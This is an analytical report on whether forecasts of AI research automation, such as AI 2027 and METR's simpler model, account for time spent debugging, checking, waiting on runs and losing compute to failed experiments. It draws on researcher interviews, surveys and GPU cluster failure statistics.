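The two-year change had several causes. AI 2027's timeline model assumed that software progress never got harder, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the speed of progress. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. They had also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before reaching the superhuman coder milestone. The model assumed that an AI halfway to that milestone in effective compute, on a log scale, would also be halfway there in research speedup, on a log scale. Lifland estimated that a superhuman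 coder would speed up research 8.5 times, which implies a speedup of nearly 3 times for the halfway AI. The new model gives much lower speedups for these earlier systems, and about half of that reduction came from fixing a bug in the old code.

The forecasters didn't base any of the five years on time needed for debugging, checking or release. The year for experiment compute comes closest to covering these steps, because a company without enough chips can't test its ideas, however quickly AI writes the code.

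### A simpler model in which AI never does everything

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to the time-horizon trend. One parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its central equation is short:

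*growth rate of software efficiency = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)*

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 90 per cent each of those tasks gets ten times the labour it would get without automation. Work on one task can't make up for any shortage on another. The share f gets closer to 100 per cent but never reaches it.

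Under these rules, the tasks left to people limit how much automation speeds up research. The share f covers all AI research tasks, including checking results and merging changes, and some tasks can stay with people indefinitely. The exponent α is also small, between roughly 0.1 and 0.35 in Kwa's ranges. With α at 0.2 and compute fixed, automating 90 per cent of the tasks makes research 1.6 times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it 2.5 times as fast.

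Even so, the model's median date for AI to do 99 per cent of AI research is in 2032, partly because compute keeps growing, by 2.6 times a year until 2029, and contributes more to research output than labour does. The date depends most on how quickly better software leads to more automated tasks and how quickly further improvements get harder. Kwa found that the date falls after 2036 only with pessimistic values for both. He called his parameter values educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the exercise.

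Kwa's model assumes that once AI can do a task, the task never slows research again, so it includes no time for people to supervise that work. Its starting point may partly account for supervision. One of Kwa's guesses is that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, which implies a speedup of 1.33 to 2 times. If he based that guess on observed speedups, they already reflect the time people spent supervising. But the model also has no term for the length of a training run or for release. Steps that take a fixed amount of time matter more when research output has grown several hundredfold, as it does in most of his simulations by 2035.

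### From time horizons to coding speed

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount.

The larger change to the method came in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made coding uplift the preferred way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The update kept the time horizon as an alternative and added another, the growth of a leading AI company's revenue. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, but it is easier to guess how much AI would have to speed up engineers before a company would rather lose the engineers than the AI.

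They explained the idea with a model that has only three inputs. It extrapolates the growth of uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

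If today's uplift is measured on real work, it already accounts for the time engineers spend debugging, reviewing and merging. The objection that the forecast leaves out this time is therefore much weaker, at least for the present.

But the inputs are estimates based on studies and surveys with differing results. METR found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought its study underestimated the speedup because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4 times in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times lies between these figures. Starting from 1.2 instead would add about a year to the three-input forecast.

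The five-month doubling time also relies partly on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. That would mean a doubling time of about two months, or three and a half after adjusting for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo chose a longer one in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. As the August forecasters pointed out, staff who always exaggerate by a similar factor can still get the growth rate about right. The surveys would be more misleading if staff exaggerated more in the second than in the first.

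An accurate measurement today also wouldn't show which tasks will limit uplift later. Suppose that 4 of every 100 hours of an engineer's work go to review that AI never speeds up. An uplift of 20 means doing all 100 hours of work in five, so AI has to fit the other 96 into one. If the speedup on that other work keeps doubling every five months, as the overall uplift did in Kokotajlo's estimate, the Automated Coder arrives after about 32 months instead of 21.

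A similar question arises about the full model's curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The forecasters chose a curve that eventually passes 100 per cent because one that levelled off at exactly 100 would always leave some important coding task that people did better, which they consider unrealistic. They may well be right, but growth in uplift at around 2 is weak evidence about the last few per cent of tasks.

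Coding uplift also covers only coding. The forecast still accounts for waiting for runs, failed runs and interpreting results through experiment compute, research taste and the 2024 rate of software progress. In August, the forecasters added retraining time to this part of the model by simulating the leading AI model's training run.

Kokotajlo also used a check that doesn't depend on any of these parameters. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that real progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75 per cent. The measured pace already reflects delays from failed runs and late releases, so a forecaster can use the ratio to correct for all of them at once. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.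 The correction assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 and early 2026 will slow a period of much heavier automation by the same proportion.

### The November 2026 forecast

If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, the August version of the model underestimated how soon AI would speed up progress. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the company's roughly twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI contributing that much by November was below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

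AI progress was faster than the model predicted. If the model had left out large delays, we would expect the opposite. This doesn't show that the model counts every delay, since another mistake, such as underrating AI's research taste, could have hidden a missing one. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that debugging and checking had been slowing AI progress far more than the forecasters assumed.

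They responded with several new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the levels of automation Anthropic reports for its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |

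The forecasters expect this milestone in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

The February date comes from running the existing model many times with different parameters and discarding the simulations in which AI's contribution didn't match. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required AI to have been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

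The 1.7 figure captures more than coding uplift does, because it describes the progress of a whole company. It includes the effects of failed experiments, disappointing results and slow merges at Anthropic up to the autumn of 2026. But filtering the simulations can't add a term that the model lacks. If waiting for runs to finish becomes the main constraint at ten times today's speed, the simulations that pass the filter won't show it any better than the discarded ones did.

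The filter also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that experiment compute probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic's experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no change in how much AI helped. Requiring AI's contribution to be 1.7 would then select simulations in which AI is too powerful.

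Tadepalli also has doubts about the step from superhuman AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. That step may require data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. METR's assessment has no bearing on this step.

One way to test self-reported speedups is to ask how many colleagues researchers would give up to keep their AI. Tadepalli had earlier used a serial labour acceleration of 7 to account for most of Anthropic's faster progress. In the AI Futures Model, the number of staff counts by its square root, so working seven times faster is worth having 49 times the staff. On that basis, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI, and Tadepalli suspects that its researchers would disagree. When OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount,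 which implies an acceleration of only about 1.3. But OpenAI asked them to compare current AI with its older model GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 excludes any acceleration from GPT-5.2 itself.

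## How do AI researchers spend their working hours?

A forecast can safely fold debugging and checking into a broader estimate only if their share of the work stays steady, and there is very little evidence on what that share is. The best source on AI research is a set of eight interviews from 2024. Apparently no one has published a study timing the working week of researchers at a leading AI company. The larger surveys mostly cover other sciences, and several measure how often people use AI, which is a poor guide to how long they spend on each task.

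### Eight interviews from 2024

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each on behalf of Epoch AI. Owen set aside only 10 to 20 minutes of each interview to discuss the person's daily work and spent the rest mainly on predictions and on tests for AI agents. Three worked at large industry labs or had recently done so, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a start-up. Owen found them through their publications, professional contacts and referrals.

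They described research as a loop with four stages:

- creating hypotheses, which includes choosing a direction and planning particular experiments
- designing experiments, which includes writing a first working version, making existing code more efficient, and debugging
- running experiments, which includes allocating chips, launching jobs and watching for failures
- analysing results, which means working out whether they support the hypothesis and why the system behaved as it did.

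Seven of the eight also mentioned reading other people's work, and six talked about the importance of communication, mostly informal discussion within a project.

Debugging can repeat the research loop on a smaller scale. A researcher who hits a bug has to guess at the cause, design a small test, run it and interpret the result. One participant described tracing a failure to load a saved model by going back to a single machine and then adding the other parts one at a time. Someone keeping a diary could reasonably record time spent debugging this way as designing experiments, running them or analysing results.

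Six participants stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses. Owen concluded from their descriptions that this work takes little time of its own, though he couldn't say how much because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. All eight participants said engineering and debugging can be very time-consuming. Owen's two write-ups differ on senior staff. In the full report, he wrote that engineering was a core part of the work "in most cases" and that senior people did less of it. In a shorter summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), he wrote that it was core in all cases, even for people who had become more senior.

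Only one participant gave a figure for debugging, estimating that it takes about 70 per cent of coding time if everything after the code first fails counts as debugging. That is a generous definition, and converting the figure into a share of the week would require knowing how much of the week is spent coding. Another participant said that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60 per cent of their time. This person had spent at least a month coding variants of sparse attention, which lets a model relate the parts of a text to each other with less computation. A third participant thought the same agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

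A forecast can depend heavily on how much of researchers' coding time goes to debugging. Suppose a researcher codes for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and spends 70 per cent of that time debugging, which leaves 6 hours for writing code. An AI that makes her writing ten times as fast but doesn't help with debugging cuts her week to 34.6 hours, a speedup of about 1.16. If debugging took only 30 per cent of her coding time, the same AI would give a speedup of about 1.46. An AI that made both writing and debugging ten times as fast would give a speedup of about 1.8 in either case.

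The interviews also suggest that some overhead grows with the size of the experiments. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, but two who were directly involved in large ones described running them as a considerable part of the job. One maintained a big spreadsheet of planned training jobs, and the other had to keep cluster faults from stopping runs midway. A study of graduate students would probably miss much of this work.

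Participants also distinguished between bugs that produce an error message and bugs that don't. Three stressed that bugs with an error message might be easier to fix. One said that an AI able to find bugs without an error message would be "infinitely more useful". The reshuffled training passages in the opening example were a bug of this kind. Three participants still thought that fixing fairly easy bugs faster could make a significant difference.

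When Owen asked what AI would automate over the next five years, all eight interviewees expected it to automate implementation work such as coding and debugging. They thought forming hypotheses and interpreting results would be harder to automate. They disagreed much more about the pace. Two expected agents to write and run experiments from a description in ordinary language, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect on research. The two who expected agents to run experiments look right about coding so far, since AI was already writing almost all of Anthropic's code by January 2026, according to one of its engineers. The job described in the interviews has therefore changed a great deal since then.

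Some participants warned that automation could add work. All four who discussed reliability said that people would have to inspect an unreliable AI's work, and that slow inspection might cancel the benefit. One asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent reports that a new method failed, since the fault could be in the method or in the agent's code. Two others pointed out that researchers need to know the details of an implementation to understand its results. Researchers therefore learn how an experiment works partly by coding it, and those who hand over the coding may have to do that learning separately.

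### Older studies of machine-learning teams

Before large language models, people who studied machine-learning teams paid more attention to data. Amershi and colleagues (2019), in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft and surveyed 551. They described nine stages of work, from setting requirements and collecting, cleaning and labelling data to training, deploying and monitoring a model. Results from later stages often sent a team back to an earlier one. Many respondents named obtaining and managing data as a leading difficulty. The study also described how changing one model can upset others that depend on it, which adds integration work. Its ranking of difficulties doesn't show how many hours each one takes.

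In 2016 the data-labelling company CrowdFlower asked data scientists which activity took up the most time. Sixty per cent chose cleaning and organising data, and 19 per cent chose collecting it. These percentages are shares of respondents, not of working time, though people often cite them as evidence that data scientists spend about 80 per cent of their time preparing data.

Microsoft's teams were mostly adding machine learning to products for customers, often using data specific to one product. Researchers at a frontier AI company work on shared training recipes and very large runs, so the old proportions probably don't apply to them. But Owen's participants described similar repeated returns to earlier stages and entangled changes. One also said that creating and curating datasets still took significant research effort.

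### What Anthropic's staff use AI for

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its employees, interviewed 53 and examined internal data from Claude Code, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. These employees' work is much closer to what the forecasts describe, although the sample mixed researchers with other engineers.

Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* reported that debugging was the most common coding use of Claude, at 55 per cent. That figure is a share of people, not of working time. In the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents reported how often they used Claude for each task, from "never" to "daily". Someone who uses Claude for debugging every day might spend ten minutes on it or six hours.

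Data on how customers use Claude Code have a similar limitation. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while people used the tool more for running code, analysing data and writing documents. If total sessions doubled over that period, the number of debugging sessions would have stayed about the same. Agents may also be fixing more bugs during sessions counted as other work. And most of these users aren't AI researchers.

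### What scientists in other fields report

The largest recent survey of time use covers science in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who reported a net time saving from AI put it at just under seven hours a week on average, and they mostly used the time for more research.

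Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41 per cent of survey respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. Hall notes that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

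Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. It isn't clear whether this should be subtracted from the seven hours, because Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes them as a net saving. If respondents had already allowed for checking, subtracting it again would count it twice.

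These results don't transfer directly to AI research. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that health and life scientists reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation, which for them means laboratory tests. In computer science, checking can mean reading code. Researchers in computational fields can test ideas entirely on a computer, but he said they are still limited by access to compute, the cost of large simulations, and the quality of data and benchmarks. AI researchers could therefore also build up a backlog of untested ideas, due to a shortage of chips rather than laboratory space.

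A longer backlog doesn't prove that research has slowed down either. Codreanu's team didn't assess the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If a laboratory still tests ten ideas a year but now chooses them from a hundred candidates instead of twenty, its backlog is much longer, but it may also be choosing better ideas.

Anthropic has estimated how scientists divide their time, again across all sciences. For Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), the company analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives these figures:

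| Task | Estimated share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data analysis takes up a much larger share of Claude Code sessions than of researchers' time, while data gathering takes up a much smaller share. Estimating researchers' hours from their use of AI would therefore greatly overstate the time they spend on analysis and understate the time they spend on gathering data, both of which are large tasks. Gathering data often involves physical work, and people may develop ideas during sessions that Anthropic classified as something else. Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in life and health sciences, who ranked forming ideas as the most important activity for research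 results, though it takes only about 7 per cent of the estimated time. Owen's participants described the same contrast in AI research.

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to AI from 1,819 academic scientists, some of them computer scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This measure misses any checking outside the conversation, such as running the code or repeating a calculation by hand.

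The next table puts together what these sources have to offer on time alone. A cell is empty if there is no figure.

| Source | Coding | Debugging | Waiting | Analysis | Coordination | Checking AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen: AI researchers | 60% of one person's time, including running experiments | 70% of another person's coding time | | | | |
| Anthropic: its own staff | | | | | | |
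| Codreanu and colleagues: all sciences | | | | | | More than a quarter of the time saved, for 46% of those who save time |
| EconoTimes, on Anthropic's estimates: all sciences | | | | 27.6% of working time | | |
| Liao and colleagues: academic science | | | | | | |

The two figures for AI research come from two people in 2024, before agents did most of the coding. They show that debugging can be a large part of the job, but they can't support any particular share in a forecast. For example, Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding when he calculates research output per person. The interviews are consistent with half, but also with much more or less.

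### How to measure the hours

Owen suggested measuring researchers' time by recording their screens. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues developed this idea in more detail in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, calling it an "AI-powered Toggl" after a commercial time-tracking app. An AI system would classify the activity on each researcher's screen. The company would then report the mean and median share of time its researchers spend on each category, and repeat this over time.

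Eight of the proposed categories cover ordinary research:

- writing and debugging code
- designing experiments
- running and monitoring them
- analysing results
- reading papers
- designing systems
- meetings and collaboration
- setting up tools.

Three more cover work with AI: giving instructions to coding assistants, reviewing their output, and debugging their behaviour or output. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift of hours from the other eight to these three as strong evidence of automation.

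Such data would help test the forecasts that absorb overhead, because it would show whether reviewing or debugging was taking up a growing share of researchers' time. The proposed categories would need some changes first, because they combine writing code with debugging it, unless the fault is in an AI's work, and have no separate category for merging changes.

Waiting would be difficult to capture even with better categories. A researcher who starts a three-day run may spend an hour monitoring it and the rest of the time on another project. She would log one hour for the first project, even though it was held up for three days. To find delays like this, a company would also have to record when each experiment started and finished and which later decisions depended on it.

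Chan and colleagues list other limitations. Time spent on a task is a poor measure of the quality of the result. Software can't easily record somebody thinking about a problem away from the office, or the extra concentration that reviewing AI's work may take. A change in the company's priorities can also shift the mix of tasks. Comparing researchers is hard when they have different skills and work on different problems. The software still had to be developed when they made the proposal, and employees might object to it on privacy grounds.

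Asking people would be easier, and Chan and colleagues also recommend regular staff surveys. Their sample questions include how many hours a week AI saves on a given task and how the person's daily tasks have changed. But people may overrate a tool because it is new, or underrate it once they are used to it and expect more. In METR's 2025 timed trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

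Errors can also come from what people count as their job. Chan and colleagues point out that a researcher may stop reporting the time saved on an automated task because the task no longer seems part of the work. A survey with a fixed list of tasks may also miss new ones, such as reading an agent's logs. If AI saves a researcher five hours of coding but adds three hours of reading logs, a survey that asks only about coding will record five hours saved instead of two. The participant who gave the 70 per cent figure for debugging recognised that even an honest and careful answer depends on definitions.

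Another of their proposals would show whether the checking works. Companies would randomly sample AI-generated code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs. For each one, they would record what review it received, what faults people found, how serious these were, and whether they were found during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. Together with a time log, these records would help to interpret a fall in reviewing hours. If serious faults don't become more common and aren't found later than before, checking has probably become more efficient or less necessary. Otherwise, the company may simply be checking less, and will have to spend the saved hours on debugging later.

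## How much computing goes into failed and discarded experiments?

Bugs and failed runs use up computing time as well as researchers' hours. Computing time is much better recorded, because the software that manages a computing cluster logs every job people submit. In several forecasts, a shortage of compute for experiments limits automated research, so wasted computing time could matter more than wasted researchers' hours.

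People use "failed experiment" for three things. A machine can break down partway through a run. A bug can make the results worthless, as in the opening example. Or the experiment can work as planned and show that the idea is no good. Breakdowns and bugs waste computing, but a sound experiment with a negative result doesn't, because researchers learn which idea to drop.

Cluster logs don't separate these events because they only show whether a job completed, crashed or was stopped by its owner. The overnight test in the opening example would count as completed, since nothing crashed. A researcher who stops a run early may have spotted a bug, found a stalled machine or already got the answer.

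### Most failed jobs are small

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs run in late 2017 on Philly, Microsoft's service for training machine-learning models. These jobs predate large language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 at Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory datacentre for developing language models, which has 4,704 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing).

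| How the job ended | Philly: share of jobs | Philly: share of GPU time | Acme: share of jobs | Acme: share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 69.3% | 44.5% | about half | 20–30% |
| Stopped by its owner | 13.5% | 37.7% | about 7% | over 60% |
| Failed | 17.2% | 17.8% | about 40% | about 10% |

Acme's failed jobs used little computing because most of them crashed early. The most common faults were type errors, in which code receives the wrong kind of data. They stopped 620 jobs, on average within a minute, and accounted for 0.06 per cent of the GPU time used by all failed jobs. Faults in the links between GPUs stopped only 54 jobs but accounted for 30 per cent of that time. Those jobs used 800 GPUs on average and had been running for more than 14 hours. Infrastructure faults as a whole caused 11 per cent of the failures and accounted for 82 per cent of the GPU time.

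The share of jobs that fail can differ greatly from the share of computing they use, as an invented example shows. A laboratory starts 100 jobs in a week. Forty of them crash after six minutes on 8 GPUs, using 32 GPU-hours. Another 59 run for five hours on 8 GPUs and finish. The last trains a large model on 1,000 GPUs for 100 hours and also finishes. Forty per cent of the jobs have failed, but they used only 0.03 per cent of the computing. If instead all the small jobs finish and a bug ruins the large one, 1 per cent of the jobs have failed and 96 per cent of the computing is lost.

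Acme's 10 per cent probably overstates how much computing breakdowns waste. Large training runs regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model's state from which they can restart. A run that breaks down after 14 hours, half an hour after its last checkpoint, loses only that half hour of training plus the time to restart, but all 14 hours go into the failure statistics.

The jobs that people stopped used most of Acme's GPU time, and they are harder to interpret. Some had reached the desired performance sooner than expected. Others had badly chosen settings, or needed adjusting after the model suddenly got worse. Some had stalled without an error message and kept their GPUs occupied until somebody noticed. The 60 per cent therefore includes successes, useful negative results and waste, and nobody has published the proportions.

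Even the share of computing lost to failed jobs depends on how people count it. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) puts it at 9.3 per cent of GPU time in clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime and at more than a third in Philly. The Philly figure is about twice the one Jeon and colleagues gave for the same cluster.

### Breakdowns in large training runs

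A final training run uses thousands of GPUs at once, and it usually stops if any of them fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, and roughly 78 per cent of these stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Still, Meta spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Software handled almost all the restarts, and only three stops required significant work by staff.

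Companies have since improved on that figure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97 per cent for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance's system keeps spare machines ready and removes a whole group of suspect machines at once, without waiting to identify the faulty one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta reached 95 to 97 per cent on about 32,000 GPUs.

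Larger clusters undo some of this progress. With 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a fault every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole run takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time. Meta's new method divides the GPUs into groups that each train a copy of the model, so the other groups can continue while one restarts. This cuts the delay to about 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80 per cent.

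The start-up Reflection AI had a lower useful share than ByteDance and Meta. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a share of 77 per cent for the training of its first open model, which ran on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days. Excluding the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other purposes, the share would be about 83 per cent. It reached 92.3 per cent in the last fifth of the run, after a set of fixes.

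| Training run | GPUs | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | about 16,000 | over 90% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta (2026) | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting everything (2026) | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, restarting one group (2026) | about 100,000 | 80% |
| Reflection AI (2026) | 6,144 | 77%, then 92.3% after fixes |

These percentages can miss some of the computing lost to interruptions. Reflection's run restarted 103 times, typically within ten minutes, but then took about half an hour to get back to 90 per cent of full speed. The company counts these slow periods as useful training. Over the whole run, they made the chips about a seventh less productive than they were at a steady pace.

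Faults without a clear error message are now among the slowest to fix. ByteDance's system recovers from the most common GPU error in about a minute and a half on average, but takes more than an hour when a calculation produces an invalid number. Such numbers can come from bad data, a bug or a chip that occasionally miscalculates. At Meta, 37 such interruptions came from seven machines, and finding the cause took several hours to several days.

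Bugs also reach large runs, partly because companies keep changing the code while a model trains. At ByteDance, 17 per cent of the incidents on its training platform were deliberate restarts to change code or data. Engineers sometimes repeat several training steps after a change to check that the results match exactly, so some of the lost time goes to integration and verification. That time can be well spent, since in two of ByteDance's runs, successive improvements to the code made the chips 1.25 and 1.58 times as productive as they were at the start.

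### How much computing goes into experiments?

Final training runs take only a small part of a company's research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The other 90 per cent paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

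The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so part of it was a projection. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share spent on final runs from 10 per cent to 8, so the assumption matters little.

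The cost of the final runs is less certain, because OpenAI doesn't publish it. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Within those ranges, 70,000 GPUs running for 120 days at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $400 million. For most other models, Epoch estimated how many calculations training took and converted that into dollars. Epoch included models released up to the end of March 2025, because companies train models some months before releasing them.

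Two Chinese companies have since published their research computing costs in order to sell shares. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, with wide margins of error. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found something similar in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, using the internal records of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer. They calculated that development took 82.2 per cent of the computing for the institute's Olmo 3 language models. Earlier work on simpler training methods had put development's share at about half.

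Not all of this 80 or 90 per cent was wasted. Morrison and colleagues' development figure includes sound experiments as well as failed runs, and Epoch's remainder also includes synthetic data, some of which may have been used to train the final models. The dollar figures also overstate how many calculations the experiments performed. Denain and Wu point out that GPUs do less work per dollar in experiments than in final runs, because they sit idle between runs and during debugging.

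*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) counts all the runs behind the speech model Moshi. Failed runs were ten times as common as *ablations*, tests that change or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, but they used less computing each. Nearly 90 per cent of the computing went into 13 per cent of the runs. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) attributes about 70 per cent of the development costs for an earlier set of Allen Institute models to the two largest sizes in development. If bugs mostly ruin small runs, as at Acme, they waste a much smaller share of the computing than their number suggests.

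### Would AI researchers waste less?

AI agents could reduce this waste by checking code before a run starts and monitoring the run day and night. They could also add to it by launching experiments that no one has properly thought through. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about what abundant AI labour would change. The interviews used a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee, each with the employee's skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company therefore has 900 times as much labour, while its computing for experiments and training grows only at the usual rate.

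The researchers expected AI progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. Most of them said the main obstacle was the time needed to run experiments. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so extra labour wouldn't bring an enormous speedup.

The interviewers also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if no experiment ever had a bug. The share of time that bugs now take up can be calculated from this speedup. For example, if experiments would go twice as fast without bugs, then bugs take up half the time. The table shows this share alongside the researchers' estimates.

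| Researcher | Overall AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Implied share of experiment time lost to bugs | Better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3x | 1.3x | 23% | 1.15x |
| 2 | about 3x | 1.5–2x | 33–50% | less than from removing bugs |
| 3 | 20x | 2–5x | 50–80% | 2–4x |
| 4 | 2.5–10x | 2–5x | 50–80% | 2–5x |
| 5 | 3–10x | 1.05x | 5% | 1.1–1.15x |

The researchers' estimates imply that bugs take up between 5% and 80% of experiment time. They may have meant different things by "bug". A broad definition includes running an experiment and then realising that it answered the wrong question. One researcher thought that avoiding such mistakes would bring a significant gain. The kind of research also matters, since reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) tends to produce more coding errors.

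The numbers are rough guesses and aren't always consistent. Researcher 5 expected progress to become 3 to 10 times as fast but gave small estimates for every specific saving the interviewers suggested. Multiplied together, even the highest of those estimates would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, so most of the gain would have to come from elsewhere. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional contacts and thought this group best represented people who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents wrote most of the code.

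Removing bugs could save a lot of time without saving much computing. The bug in the opening example used one night of computing but took two days of the researcher's time. Forethought's interviewees said that writing the code accounts for most of the cost of small experiments, while large ones lose little time to bugs because researchers usually test the code at a smaller scale first. An AI that debugs well would therefore help most with small experiments, and would help less at a company that already has more working experiments than its chips can run.

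Suppose, as an invented example, that a company loses 10 per cent of its experiment compute to breakdowns and 20 per cent to bugs, and uses the other 70 per cent for sound experiments. If AI prevented every bug, the company would have 90 per cent for sound experiments, or 1.29 times as much as before. If AI also prevented every breakdown, the company would have 1.43 times as much. In Kwa's forecast, computing grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which would bring the same gains in about three and five months respectively.

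If careless agents let bugs use up half of the computing, only 40 per cent would be left for sound experiments, and the company would get 0.57 times as much from its chips as before. It would have good reason to prevent this. Jeon and colleagues suggested running each job on a single GPU first, which would take little computing and catch many simple errors. This test wouldn't catch bugs that let the program run normally but make the result wrong.

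Forecasts fitted to past research already include the usual share of wasted computing. We can't yet tell whether AI will raise or lower that share, because the records so far come from clusters where people decided what to run.

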